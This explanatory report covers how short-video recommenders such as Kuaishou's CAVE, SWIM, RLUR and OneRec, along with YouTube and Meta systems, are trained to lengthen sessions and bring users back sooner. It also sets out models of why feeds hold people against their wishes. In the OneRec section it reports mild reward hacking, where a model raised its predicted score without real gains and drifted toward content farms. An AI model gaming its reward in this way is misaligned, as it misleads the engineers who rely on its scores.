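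CAVE then averages the points over the places where a user might stop. In the mixed list above, 10% of users leave after one post and get 10 points, 9% leave after two posts and get 16, and 81% get all 26. The average is 1 + 1.44 + 21.06 = 23.5, as before. CAVE and SWIM's formula give the same answer when the probabilities are the same.

CAVE learns those probabilities differently from the other system. It adjusts its interest-based part until the predicted value of the whole list matches the value in the log, rather than training that part directly on whether people left after each post. The team tested CAVE on data from 100,000 Kuaishou users and released the data publicly. On a measure of how well the model ranks lists for each user, where guessing would score 50%, CAVE scored 76.1%. The score fell to 66.1% without the interest-based part and to 72.3% without the random part. Among 5,000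 very active users, however, removing the random part hurt performance more than removing the interest-based part. Much of the pattern in exits may therefore have little to do with the particular posts, which would limit how much a better list can achieve.

SWIM, which Pu and colleagues published in August 2026, replaces the fixed curve with a separate continuation probability for each position, so it can represent a sudden loss of users after, say, the fourth post. It also accounts for how many batches the user has already seen, how they reacted to the previous one and how much they have engaged during the session. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that CAVE's curve can still help when exits follow a smooth pattern.

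Pu and colleagues compared SWIM and CAVE on RecFlow, the public data from Kuaishou's funnel. They measured performance with NDCG, which is higher when the videos people watched appear nearer the top. SWIM scored 0.203 and CAVE 0.196. When they removed the continuation probabilities from SWIM and just added up the rewards, its score fell to 0.195. Removing either of the other two components they tested lowered the score less.

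SurvEval, which Yan and Li of the American company Intuit Credit Karma published in November 2026, also estimates an exit probability at each position. It predicts each type of engagement separately, then combines the predictions. In their tests on public data, Yan and Li had to infer when people left. For KuaiRand, another set of Kuaishou logs, they placed the exit at the point after which every video had a very short viewing time. For Avito, they used the last ad a person clicked. Both rules can be wrong, because a person may skip several dull videos without leaving the app, or keep reading ads without clicking any.

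SurvEval's NDCG was 0.852 on KuaiRand, against 0.845 for CAVE, and 0.745 on Avito, against 0.737. Yan and Li didn't test SurvEval on live users or compare it with SWIM. The published scores don't show whether SurvEval or SWIM is better, because the papers set up their tests differently. For example, CAVE scores 0.731 on KuaiRand in Pu and colleagues' paper and 0.845 in Yan and Li's.

Offline scores like these have a more basic weakness. They reward a model for moving videos that people watched to the top of the list, but only live tests can show whether people stay longer when they see the videos in that order.

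### What happened in live tests

Kuaishou often reports test results in LT7, or seven-day lifetime. Wang (2023) explains in *Methodologies for Improving Modern Industrial Recommender Systems* that this is the average number of days on which active users opened the app during a seven-day window. It ranges from one to seven, so it measures how often people return rather than the share who return. Changes are usually tiny, and *Coarse-to-fine Dynamic Uplift Modeling for Real-time Video Recommendation* (2024) notes that Kuaishou considers even changes on the order of 0.01% significant.

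| Change to the system | What it replaced | Length and share of traffic in the new version | Time spent | LT7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different generators | One generator with 50 shuffled lists | 7 days, 20% | +0.481% (watching) | Not reported |
| CAVE | Evaluator without exit probabilities | At least 14 days, 12.5% | +0.068% (watching) | +0.065% |
| FlashEvaluator | Evaluator that scores lists one by one | 7 days, 10% | +0.142% (in the app) | +0.039% |
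| SWIM | CAVE | 7 days, 5% | +0.351% (in the app) | +0.048% |

FlashEvaluator, unlike the other two evaluators, addresses computing delay. It compares 50 lists with one another in a single pass, which cut the delay by 44%, leaving time to consider more lists.

In SWIM's test, Pu and colleagues kept the generators and all the earlier stages the same, so the gains came from choosing differently among the proposed lists. The 95% confidence intervals for the gains were 0.27% to 0.42% for time in the app and 0.01% to 0.09% for LT7. This is good evidence that the choice of list affects how long people stay, but weaker evidence for continuation probabilities in particular, because SWIM also predicts rewards differently from CAVE.

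The gains are small for any one person. Kuaishou's users spend an average of more than two hours a day in the app, so an increase of 0.351% is about 25 seconds. If the gain held for all 400 million daily users, it would total about 2.8 million hours a day. If people use the app on six days out of seven on average, the 0.048% rise in LT7 means one extra day of use per week for about every 350 users.

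Most of the extra time must therefore have come from people using the app for longer on days when they would have opened it anyway. SWIM's gain in time was about five times CAVE's, but its gain in return visits, as measured by LT7, was slightly smaller, although the uncertainty is too large to say which system raised LT7 more. The test had room for only one full seven-day window, so it doesn't establish that the effect lasts.

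### Finding a follow-up from the content

These evaluators learn from past behaviour, so they have little data for assessing a combination that never appeared in the logs. At Meta, *NEXT* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, to infer what someone might want after a particular video.

The model receives still frames, on-screen text and a transcript of the speech from a video. If the video is marked as part one of a series, the system links it to part two. Otherwise the model writes a search query for what might come next, such as the answer to a riddle, the result of an experiment or more about a person in the video. An ordinary video search finds candidates, and the model rejects those that are similar to the first video but don't follow on from it. The system also uses signs from viewers' behaviour, such as searching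 for something straight after watching or writing "part 2?" in the comments.

The service does all this in advance. When someone likes or saves a video, or watches most of it, the service looks up its stored follow-ups and inserts one into the upcoming feed. If there are several, the usual ranking model picks the one that best suits the viewer.

Liu and colleagues tested the system for several weeks on a short-video service with about 100 million users. Watch time rose by 0.53%, and the number of distinct videos people saw rose by 0.51%. The team reported no figure for retention. They relied on a live test because offline scores are based on logs that favour what people have already watched, so they penalise follow-ups that are "novel but logically coherent".

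NEXT can propose a pairing that would be hard to find from behaviour alone, though it doesn't estimate exits or compare whole lists. It is also easier to understand than most systems of this kind, because the search query gives a readable reason for many of the pairings, even though nobody at Meta chose them individually. Liu and colleagues want to extend the method to chains of several videos, but warn that relying too heavily on one chain could narrow what people see.

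### What the winning lists contain

The papers on CAVE, SWIM and SurvEval don't describe the winning lists. The CAVE paper plots predicted and actual exits for four users but doesn't identify the videos they were watching. Pu and colleagues mention repetition and fatigue as reasons for leaving but don't report whether SWIM's lists were less repetitive than CAVE's. Engineers can deploy a better evaluator without knowing what the winning lists contained, because an A/B test only has to show that the new version performs better.

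Yang and colleagues come closest to examining the contents. When they replaced a single generator with three different ones, watch time rose by 0.481%, but the range of video categories barely changed (+0.012%, not statistically significant). They later added another generator to a system that had eight. The evaluator chose the new generator's lists for about 18% of requests, and variety within lists rose by 11.2%. Shares and the number of substantial views increased, but the 0.031% rise in watch time was not significant.

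So people watched for longer in one test without seeing a measurably wider range of categories, and saw much more variety in the other without clearly watching for longer. This is evidence against assuming that real lists do better for the same reason as the mixed list in the worked example. It isn't decisive, because counting categories doesn't capture the order of the videos or differences in mood, length or creator.

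In FlashEvaluator's live test, exposure for new videos with little viewing history rose by 2.5%. Feng and colleagues count this as a benefit to the service as a whole, but they don't report whether the new videos helped keep people watching or simply appeared alongside others that did.

Kuaishou released data on 100,000 users alongside CAVE. The data includes the order of the videos in each list, their lengths, four levels of category codes and the end of each session. Outside researchers could use it to look for sequences that people are unusually likely to continue watching. It doesn't include the lists that the evaluator rejected, so researchers can't use it to learn which combinations the evaluator preferred over others.

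## Learning from return visits over days

Kuaishou's list evaluators score a batch of videos without counting whether it brings someone back the next morning. Programs usually learn from such delayed results through reinforcement learning. The program follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to do based on what it knows about a user. It receives a score called a reward, often long after it acts, and adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time.

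*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes RLUR, a Kuaishou system that trains directly on return visits. Kuaishou had already fully launched RLUR when the paper was written. Newer systems exist, but RLUR is unusually well documented and illustrates each part of the process.

### Steering with eight weights

Each request for more videos comes with a description of the situation, known as the state. It includes the user's age, gender and location, statistics on past behaviour, and the videos from the last three requests with the user's reaction to each. Each request returns six videos, so the state lists up to 18 videos.

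Other models first predict eight reactions to every candidate video: watch time, a short view, a long view, a like, a follow, a forward, a comment and a visit to the creator's page. RLUR's action is a set of eight weights between 0 and 4, one for each prediction. Each video's score is the usual weighted sum, except that the weights can differ for every user and every request. The system shows the six videos with the highest scores.

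RLUR therefore influences the mix of videos but doesn't choose specific combinations. If it raises the weight on comments, videos that start arguments move up the ranking. It can't specify that a cooking clip should follow upsetting news, because the weighted sum scores each video separately. But the weights can change after every batch in response to the results of the last few, so a pattern could still develop over a session, such as long videos early on and short ones later. Cai and colleagues don't report which weights the policy learned, so whether it found patterns like this is unknown.

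RLUR has two kinds of reward. The immediate reward is the number of seconds watched plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares. The other is the returning time, the gap between the last request of one session and the first request of the next, which the system is trained to minimise.

### Shorter sessions, sooner returns

Suppose policy A keeps a user for 30 minutes and the user returns after 24 hours. Policy B keeps the same user for 25 minutes, and the user returns after eight hours. A system that maximises session length prefers A. RLUR's return objective instead adds up the future gaps, counting later ones for less:

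total = T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

Kuaishou set the discount γ to 0.95, so the gap 14 visits later counts about half as much as the first. If every gap is T hours, the discounted sum is T/(1 − γ). That gives 24/0.05 = 480 hours for A and 8/0.05 = 160 hours for B, so B scores better on the return objective.

The user would spend more than twice as long on the app under B, although its shorter sessions may make it look kinder. Over ten days, they would open the app about ten times and spend 4.9 hours on it under A, compared with 28 or 29 times and 11.9 hours under B. The sum of gaps includes no term that rewards time away from the app, and it would be lowest for someone who reopened the app as soon as they closed it.

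RLUR trains its policy to raise the predicted immediate reward as well as to shorten the gaps between visits, so the extra five minutes per session count in A's favour.

### Learning from a return hours later

RLUR has a second network, the critic, which predicts the total discounted returning time from the state and the eight weights.

Suppose the user leaves after a request and returns eight hours later, and the critic predicts a total of 150 hours from the new session onwards. The target for that last request is 8 + 0.95 × 150 = 150.5 hours. If the critic had predicted 170 hours, its prediction was 19.5 hours too high, and gradient descent lowers it towards the target. For earlier requests in the session, there is no gap to add, so the target is the critic's prediction at the next request. Over many sessions, information about return visits spreads backwards from the last request to the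 first.

Cai and colleagues apply the discount only between sessions. If they also applied a discount factor of 0.95 at every request, the first request in a session of 30 would be credited with only 23% of the value of the user's return.

The critic also makes it possible to improve the policy. Because the eight weights are inputs to the critic, calculus gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the predicted total. Suppose that, for this user at this moment, raising the weight on likes by 0.1 would cut the prediction by half an hour, while raising the weight on watch time by 0.1 would add 0.2 hours. The chain rule carries these effects back to the policy's parameters:

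change in total per parameter = Σ (change in total per weight) × (change in weight per parameter)

Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters so that, in similar situations, likes get more weight and watch time gets less. In this sense, the system uses gradient descent to bring people back sooner. But the gradient passes through the critic, not the user, so the policy can also drift towards weights whose value the critic overestimates, much as a search over lists picks overrated ones.

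RLUR divides each gap between visits by a forecast for that session, rather than training on raw hours like those in these examples. It does this because very active people come back quickly whatever they see, and events outside the app delay others. To make the forecast, a separate model estimates the chance that the user will return within a cut-off, which is set so that 60% of all gaps are shorter. If the cut-off is ten hours and someone has a 20% chance of returning by then, their average gap must be at least 0.8 × 10 = 8 hours. RLUR uses this lower bound as its forecast, so a return after 12 hours scores 12/8 = 1.5.

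The score is capped at 3, so for this user any gap longer than a day counts the same, whether it lasts two days or two months. The signal is therefore much better for telling quick returns from slow ones than for detecting that someone has nearly given up the service.

Cai and colleagues also train separate policies for more and less active users, so that the active group doesn't dominate. To encourage exploration, they add a bonus for viewing histories unlike earlier ones. In live use, the policy draws its weights at random from a bell curve around its best estimate, so each request tests slightly different weights on the user.

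### Simulated users and real ones

Cai and colleagues first tested RLUR on a simulator built from public Kuaishou logs. The simulator predicts how an artificial user reacts to videos, when the user leaves and on which of the next ten days the user returns. Their main comparison was with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which tries many sets of weights, keeps the best and then tries others near them.

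| Method | Average returning time (days) | Next-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 2.036 | 58.7% |
| TD3, a general-purpose reinforcement learning method | 2.009 | 59.2% |
| Basic RLUR, next gap only | 2.001 | 59.6% |
| Basic RLUR, later gaps included | 1.961 | 60.1% |
| Full RLUR | 1.892 | 61.8% |

Planning beyond the next visit shortened the average gap between visits by about an hour. The techniques for handling noisy and late returns shortened it by another hour and 40 minutes.

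Kuaishou randomly assigned users of its real service to RLUR or CEM. After about 100 days, users with RLUR opened the app 0.450% more often than those with CEM. Daily active users were up by 0.2%, next-day retention by 0.053% and seventh-day retention by 0.063%. The differences grew slowly for 80 days and then rose sharply over the next 20, so a one-week test would have missed most of the effect. Cai and colleagues don't explain the sharp rise.

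RLUR's advantage over CEM in next-day retention was about 5.3% in the simulator, 100 times the gain with real users. The simulator leaves out many things that affect whether real people return, such as their jobs, friends and other apps.

For someone who opens the app ten times a day, a rise of 0.45% means one extra visit about every three weeks. The same average would also result if 1% of users opened the app 45% more often and the other 99% didn't change.

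Even so, the average implies that at most 4.5% of users could have increased their visits by 10% or more, if everyone started at the same level and nobody opened the app less often. A large rise among many people would be consistent with this average only if other people's visits fell. The comparison measures the difference between RLUR and CEM, so it can't detect any effect they share.

### Dividing the credit within a session

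*Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) reports that another way of choosing score weights raised retention more among less active users than overall. It was tested at two ranking stages of a large video platform. At the first stage, where it replaced fixed weights, next-day retention rose by 0.015% overall and by 0.069% among less active users. At the second, where it replaced an existing reinforcement learning system, the overall rise of 0.002% was not statistically significant, but the 0.056% rise among less active users was.

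The method, a generative flow network, learns to produce each kind of session in proportion to its reward, rather than only the kinds with the highest reward. In the live test, the return reward was one divided by the gap, so a session followed by an eight-hour gap received three times the reward of one followed by a 24-hour gap. Other things being equal, the network would produce the first kind three times as often as the second. Continuing to produce lower-reward sessions helps when returns are noisy and the current best guess may be wrong.

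To divide the credit for a return among the steps of a session, the network estimates a "flow" F through each state and learns to make it balance:

F(now) × P(next, given now) = F(next) × P(now, given next)

The flow at the end of a session must match the return reward. The balance rule then passes that reward back step by step, with an added term for immediate engagement. When Liu and colleagues removed this term in simulation, clicks fell by 45% and users took 4.7% longer to return. Training on return visits alone was worse even at bringing users back, probably because return visits give little information about each step.

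Liu and colleagues say that "addictive content" can raise clicks but soon loses its appeal, and they present retention as a better target. Retention is a better target when people tire of the content, as with clickbait, but not when they feel compelled to come back to it.

*Can Psychological Heuristics Enable Long Term Optimization* describes a system Meta built for Facebook Reels that uses the peak–end rule to decide which moments in a session to credit for users' return visits. The rule holds that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its ending. The system picks out the moments likely to be most memorable, trains a model of retention on them, and adds the model's predictions to the ranking formula. In a long field experiment, daily active users and total sessions rose on Reels, a gain the paper puts at about $555 million a year in revenue. The peak–end rule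 worked best among several candidate psychological rules.

### Choosing among millions of videos

RLUR chooses weights, which avoids the harder problem of choosing directly among videos. Chen, Beutel and colleagues at YouTube had taken on that problem five years earlier in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2018). They trained a policy to assign a probability to each of millions of videos, given what the user had done so far. The policy picked candidates for later models to rank.

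REINFORCE, the algorithm they adapted, needs no critic. It adds up the user's recorded clicks or watch time after a recommendation, giving less weight to later activity, and makes that recommendation more likely in proportion to the total.

The difficulty is that older systems chose most of the videos in the log. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old system shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. A learner that ignores this ends up choosing items in proportion to their reward times their past exposure. It picks the two middle items most, about 14% of the time each, and the best item only 4.5% of the time, no more than the worst. YouTube's correction multiplies each example by

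(new policy's probability of showing the video) / (old system's probability of showing it)

With this correction, the simulated learner finds the best item. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) multiplies such ratios over several recommendations in a row, so engineers are still developing this approach.

In *The Making of a YouTube Radical*, a 2019 New York Times article, Kevin Roose called REINFORCE a kind of long-term "addiction machine". YouTube replied that the algorithm was meant to make recommendations more accurate by countering a bias towards popular videos. The engineers' paper gives some support to both accounts. Much of it is about correcting bias in the logs, and it states the goal as long-term satisfaction. But the reward is clicks or watch time, so recommending a video that leads to a lot more watching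 increases the reward, whether or not the viewers wanted to stop.

A second YouTube system, SlateQ, looked further ahead. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, assumed that a user picks at most one video from a list and that only this video affects what happens later. The value of a list then splits into separate parts:

value of list = Σ P(user picks video i) × (long-term value of video i)

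If a user has a 50% chance of picking a video with a long-term value of 20 minutes from a recommended list, and a 25% chance of picking one with a value of 60 minutes, the list has a value of 10 + 15 = 25 minutes. These values include viewing on later visits, discounted by the time in between. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day (an invented figure), a 20-minute visit tomorrow adds 18 minutes and the same visit in a week adds 9.6. The system therefore favours quick returns without predicting when the user will return.

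In three weeks of live tests on YouTube's home page, SlateQ's recommendations led to significantly more engagement time per session than those of a ranker that counted only immediate engagement. SlateQ can learn that watching a video leads people to watch more several days later. But Ie and colleagues left out the effects of order within a list, so it can't learn that a video's effect depends on which video comes before it.

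### Notifications

Unlike a feed, a notification can reach people who don't have the app open and bring them back. As early as 2018, Facebook used reinforcement learning to train a policy that decides whether to send each possible notification, according to Gauci and colleagues' paper on Horizon, the company's reinforcement learning software. The policy receives a reward for the person's later activity on Facebook and a penalty for each notification sent, which limits the volume.

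At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues added their reward for deeper sessions to the model that ranks notifications, and weekly active users rose by about 0.11%. They chose supervised training, a simpler method, over reinforcement learning because, they argue, reinforcement learning needs a lot of data, has to handle a vast number of possible actions, and depends on rewards that may not transfer from a home feed to search or notifications.

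RLUR measures returning time regardless of what prompted the visit, so if a friend's message brings someone back after an hour, the videos from the previous session get the credit.

### Models that generate the next video

Reinforcement learning has spread through feeds since 2025 mainly by way of generative recommenders, which produce a video's identity much as a language model produces a word. Kuaishou's generative model, OneRec, gives every video three codes that run from coarse to fine. The model first learns to predict the codes of videos in the log. Then, for 1% of users, it generates 512 candidates each, and a reward model scores them. Training makes a video more likely if its score is above the average for its group, and less likely if it is below:

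advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The score combines predicted reactions to a single video, such as watching and liking, and doesn't include whether the user returns to the app. According to the *OneRec Technical Report*, time in the app rose by 0.54% on Kuaishou's main app and 1.24% on its Lite version, and LT7, the average number of active days in a week, rose by 0.05% and 0.08%. These gains depended on the reward model also picking the best of the generated videos before users saw them. Without that step, time in the app rose by only 0.01% and 0.06%.

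OneRec also gives some of the clearest public evidence that an optimiser can settle on a mix of content that nobody asked for. Without extra filters, it showed far more videos from "viral content farms", accounts that mostly repost and clip other people's videos. The team lowered the reward for such videos once they passed a set share, which cut their exposure by 9.59% while watch time held steady. In another test, which rewarded only predicted viewing, watch time was 5.7% higher than on the old system, but people saw 15.5% fewer videos.

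When the model trained on its own latest output instead of an earlier version's, its predicted viewing score rose by 5.6%, but real time in the app rose by only 0.04%. The report attributes this gap to slight "reward hacking", which means raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the next version, which relies on what users actually did. The system compares how long someone played a video with how long they played earlier videos of similar length. Videos in roughly the top quarter count as successes, videos that users marked with a "dislike" count as failures, and the rest are not used in training. LT7 was 0.069% higher than with the first version on the main app and 0.034% higher on Lite.

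OneRec-V2 improved most when it could learn from reactions to its own recommendations. Comments on the main app fell by 5.0% when it was trained only on videos that the older system had shown, but rose by 6.4% when the training data included its own recommendations. In a separate test, it handled every request for 1% of traffic. Likes, follows, comments and forwards rose by 9.6% to 29.2%, but views of new videos with little history fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on Lite. A model that learns from its own recommendations can therefore greatly change which videos people see, in this case towards videos that already had an audience.

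Other companies have adopted similar training. *GenRec* (2026) describes a generative model that now runs on the home page of the Chinese shopping company JD. In a month-long test, it raised clicks by 9.5% with reinforcement learning and 8.5% without. But according to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), most of these systems reward the model for generating the item that the user chose next in the logged data. A feed trained with reinforcement learning therefore isn't necessarily optimised for return visits.

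Some recent systems optimise over longer periods. *RecoMind* (2025) optimises a whole session, and in a test with 40 million users of a video service it produced 8.85% more watches than a policy optimised only for the next step. At Kuaishou, *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to the relationship between a viewer and a creator. In a test on 20% of users in late 2024, watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. Kuaishou has 400 million daily users, and 0.021% of them is 84,000 people, far fewer than the millions of additional active users that the paper equates with a retention gain of this size.

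## Why a sequence of posts can hold someone who would rather stop

Nearly all the training signals described so far record whether people stayed or came back, but not whether they wanted to.

Economists and psychologists have proposed several reasons why people keep watching against their own wishes. Four relate to the mix and order of posts: impulse conflicts with reflection, variety holds off boredom, rewards come unpredictably, and cues trigger habits. The evidence is uneven, and much of it comes from mathematical models, animals, or people who write posts rather than scroll through them.

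### Impulse and reflection

A guest at a party quickly eats nearly all the crisps in a bowl. The host can't tell from the nearly empty bowl whether the guest loved the crisps or is hoping that someone will take the bowl away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that a company running a feed is in the same position because it infers what people want from what they do. It can therefore make them worse off even if it cares only about their welfare.

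In one model, every post has one value to the user's impulsive side and another to their reflective side. If a post appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the user considers whether to leave, and does so if they have had enough.

Four quantities describe the feed and its user:

- v is the average value of a post on reflection, while the user still wants more.
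- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the same time.
- q is the chance, after each post, that the user still wants more on reflection. Once they have had enough, further posts are worth nothing to them.
- p is the chance that a post appeals to impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session then has two parts. The user wants the first part, which lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average and brings a net gain of v − W per post. The second part is an overrun. The chance of at least one unwanted post is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, and these add up to p/(1 − p) posts on average. Each one costs the user W in lost time. So

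session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Raising p makes the session longer and the user worse off. Suppose W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9. The user then wants ten posts and gains half a point from each.

| Chance that a post appeals to impulse | Posts the user wanted | Extra posts | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
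| 0.75 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

A company that measured only session length would see steady improvement as it raised p, up to a gain of 50%. If it raised p any further, the user would expect to lose by opening the app and would stop using it altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and prove that when a company can change only p, the longest sessions always leave the user with no benefit.

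The company could have reached the same average session length of 13 posts by making the feed better. With p at zero and q raised from 0.9 to 0.923, the user wants all 13 posts and ends up with 6.5 points rather than 2.

Longer sessions can leave users worse off even when the posts don't appeal to impulse. Suppose someone wants to pair earphones with a phone, and each video takes time worth 1 point to them. One good video worth 5 points gives a net gain of 4. If the feed instead offers poor videos worth 1.5 points each, and the user needs four to find the answer, the session is four times as long and the net gain is only 2. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, either it is more moreish or it holds the user's interest for longer with posts of lower value.

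Moreishness isn't always bad, because posts that are hard to resist may also be more enjoyable. If v rises one for one with p in the example above, welfare climbs from 5 to about 9.7 as sessions lengthen from 10 posts to 12, then falls, reaching zero at about 24 posts. A company that stopped lengthening sessions at 12 posts would have served its users well, but it couldn't identify that point from session lengths alone.

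The model also covers feeds that mix several kinds of content, by taking weighted averages of each kind's p, q and v. Suppose science clips have a v of 2 and a p of 0.2, gossip clips have a v of 1.2 and a p of 0.9, and q is 0.9 for both. A feed of science alone gives sessions of about 10 posts and a welfare of 9.75. With gossip alone, the harm from the overrun would far outweigh the value of the clips, so the user would stay away. A feed of four-fifths gossip and one-fifth science holds the user for about 13 posts and gives a welfare of 0.4. A system that tried different mixtures and kept the one with the longest sessions would settle near this one, with just enough science to keep the user coming back, even if nobody had designed it to do so.

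The model draws each post independently, so the order of the posts makes no difference. It can therefore explain how a mix of posts becomes habit-forming, but not how their sequence contributes.

Its users also know how far they will overrun and allow for it before they open the app, so they never do worse than if they had stayed away. Real people may misjudge how far they will overrun. With p at 0.9, the user in the table would overrun by nine posts and lose 4 points. Someone who expected to stop after ten posts would open the app anyway and might do the same the next evening.

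Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit the model to data from a real service, so it remains conjecture that a deployed recommender has raised p and left its users worse off. To check, they suggest asking people how long they meant to stay and comparing the answers with how long they stayed. A growing gap would suggest that the feed was becoming more moreish.

### How far ahead a user has to look

People can try to retrain a feed by skipping the posts they would rather not see. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, worked out when this is worth the effort. In the model, the user's reflective side decides whether to start on a recommendation, and their impulsive side determines how long they spend on it. The algorithm tries to maximise that time and learns from what they accept or refuse.

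One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but also loves a particular singer, whose songs are distracting and hold their attention for longer. Suppose calm music is worth 10 points during work and the singer's songs are worth 8. Refusing a song costs the listener 8 points now. If the refusal works, they gain 2 points on each later recommendation, so they need four of those to break even. Counting the refused song, they have to look at least five recommendations ahead. In general, the required horizon is

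value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

The formula applies when other users' behaviour strongly biases the algorithm towards the tempting item. A less patient listener accepts the songs every time, so the algorithm keeps recommending them.

Users therefore have most trouble steering away from posts that are nearly as good as what they want. If the songs were worth 9.5 points, the listener would have to look 20 recommendations ahead to see the benefit of refusing them. If they were worth only 2, the benefit would come almost at once. Users may never think it worthwhile to correct a feed of fairly good distractions, even though they could easily correct one full of rubbish.

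Shirali found that a small, mildly annoying signal, such as an extra button to click, makes steering easier. Suppose the listener loses 1 point by clicking and the singer's songs hold them twice as long as calm music. The required horizon falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5, because the listener can show what they want by clicking instead of refusing every song. These results are theoretical too. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm already has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves, which makes the listener's task easier than it would be on a real service.

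### Boredom and recovery

Boredom normally helps people stop. Someone who has seen enough cooking clips puts the phone down, even without consciously deciding to. *Novelty Learning via Collaborative Proximity Filtering* (2016) argued that recommenders treated tastes as fixed, so users were satisfied at first but grew bored of stale, repeated suggestions.

*Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) treats satiation as a planning problem. A bandit is a program that repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the reward each one brings. In a rebounding bandit, an option loses appeal each time the program picks it and recovers while the program picks something else.

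Suppose a cooking clip is worth 10 points to a viewer who has not yet seen one. Each cooking clip adds one unit of satiation, and half of the satiation wears off before the next post. Each remaining unit takes 4 points off the next cooking clip. Football clips work the same way, and neither kind affects the other.

| Position in the feed | Only cooking | Cooking and football in turn |
|---|---|---|
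| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 8.75 |
| 6 | 6.13 | 8.75 |

A viewer who leaves as soon as the next post would be worth less than 7.5 points will leave the cooking feed after two clips. In the alternating feed, the value of the next post levels off at about 8.7 points, so the viewer stays until something other than boredom, such as tiredness or a phone call, ends the session.

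A program that always shows whichever kind of content has the most appeal at that moment will alternate without being programmed to, producing the second column. Liu and colleagues prove that this rule is the best one when every kind satiates and recovers in the same predictable way. When the kinds differ, the program has to plan ahead, for example by holding back a favourite that recovers slowly. The rates aren't known in advance, so their algorithm first tries the options methodically, then estimates how quickly each one satiates and recovers, and plans from those estimates.

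Companies manage satiation in working feeds, but none of the live tests described earlier isolates alternation as the cause of longer sessions. Kuaishou's tests of its list generators showed no consistent link between variety and watch time.

Even a clean result would not show whether people wanted to stay, because a varied feed may simply be a better one. Variety would hold people against their wishes only if it renewed their impulse to continue without renewing their considered interest. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, it would have to keep p high after the user has had enough. That is plausible for a feed that switches from cooking to football just as the viewer's attention drifts, but this explanation combines two models that have been tested only separately and in theory.

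### Unpredictable rewards

Critics often compare feeds to slot machines. The comparison comes from research on schedules of reinforcement, the rules that determine when an action brings a reward. On a fixed-ratio schedule, a rat gets food after a set number of lever presses, for example every tenth press. On a variable-ratio schedule, it gets food after an unpredictable number of presses that averages ten. On an interval schedule, it gets food for the first press after a certain delay.

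A slot machine works much like a variable-ratio schedule. If each spin has a one in ten chance of paying out, that chance is still one in ten after nine losing spins, so no point in the sequence is a better time to stop than any other.

Some animal studies suggest that unpredictable rewards have lasting effects. *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media* (2025) cites research in which animals that had received unpredictable rewards later took more risks than animals on a fixed schedule. It also cites work in which animals given amphetamine on a variable schedule later sought the drug more. In *Chronic exposure to a gambling-like schedule of reward predictive stimuli* (2014), rats that had passively received uncertain rewards over 15 days reacted more strongly to amphetamine, although the researchers called the support "provisional". The effect was much larger in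 earlier work in which rats had to act to get the reward, over 55 days. If having to act explains part of that difference, it matters for feeds, where users swipe to get each new post.

Other results suggest that unpredictability isn't essential. In *Random access to palatable food stimulates similar addiction-like responses* (2019), rats received chocolate either at a fixed time or at random times. Both groups binged, worked hard to get it, and showed a brain change that researchers use as a marker of addiction. Restricting access mattered more than making it random. Only the rats on the fixed schedule became active and warm in anticipation, and a phone might similarly become hard to ignore at the same hour every evening.

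Research on gambling helps to explain which kinds of uncertainty matter. The Centre for Gambling Research at the University of British Columbia, in its summary of a 2020 review by Zack, St George and Clark, describes a 2003 experiment that measured dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation. The response was greatest when the chance of a reward was 50%, where a yes-or-no outcome is hardest to predict. It was also greatest when the size of the reward varied most. The centre adds that uncertainty has much less effect if people don't find out the result. Speed, near-misses and losses that a gambling machine presents as wins may strengthen the effect.

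A feed shares some of these features. Posts vary in how rewarding they are, and a swipe reveals the next one within a second. But a slot machine player pays for every spin and usually gets nothing back. If a machine pays £9 on one £1 spin in ten, the player loses 10p a spin on average. A feed user gives up a few seconds per swipe, and most posts are at least mildly interesting, so the feed is closer to a machine that always pays something and varies the amount. Users react to very few of the posts they see, but they can enjoy a video without reacting to it.

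Unlike slot machines, recommenders are also built to predict what each person will like, which should make disappointing posts rarer. When VK improved its predictions of viewing time, people skipped fewer videos and got through more of them per session. If frequent disappointments were what kept people swiping, the number of videos per session should have fallen.

That test doesn't show whether people stay longer when good posts come at irregular intervals, because VK also changed which videos people saw. A direct test would give two groups feeds of equal average appeal, with the strong posts at regular places for one group and at random places for the other. None of the live tests described so far did this. If irregular spacing does keep people longer, a list evaluator could learn the pattern from logs, but it is conjecture that any deployed feed has done so.

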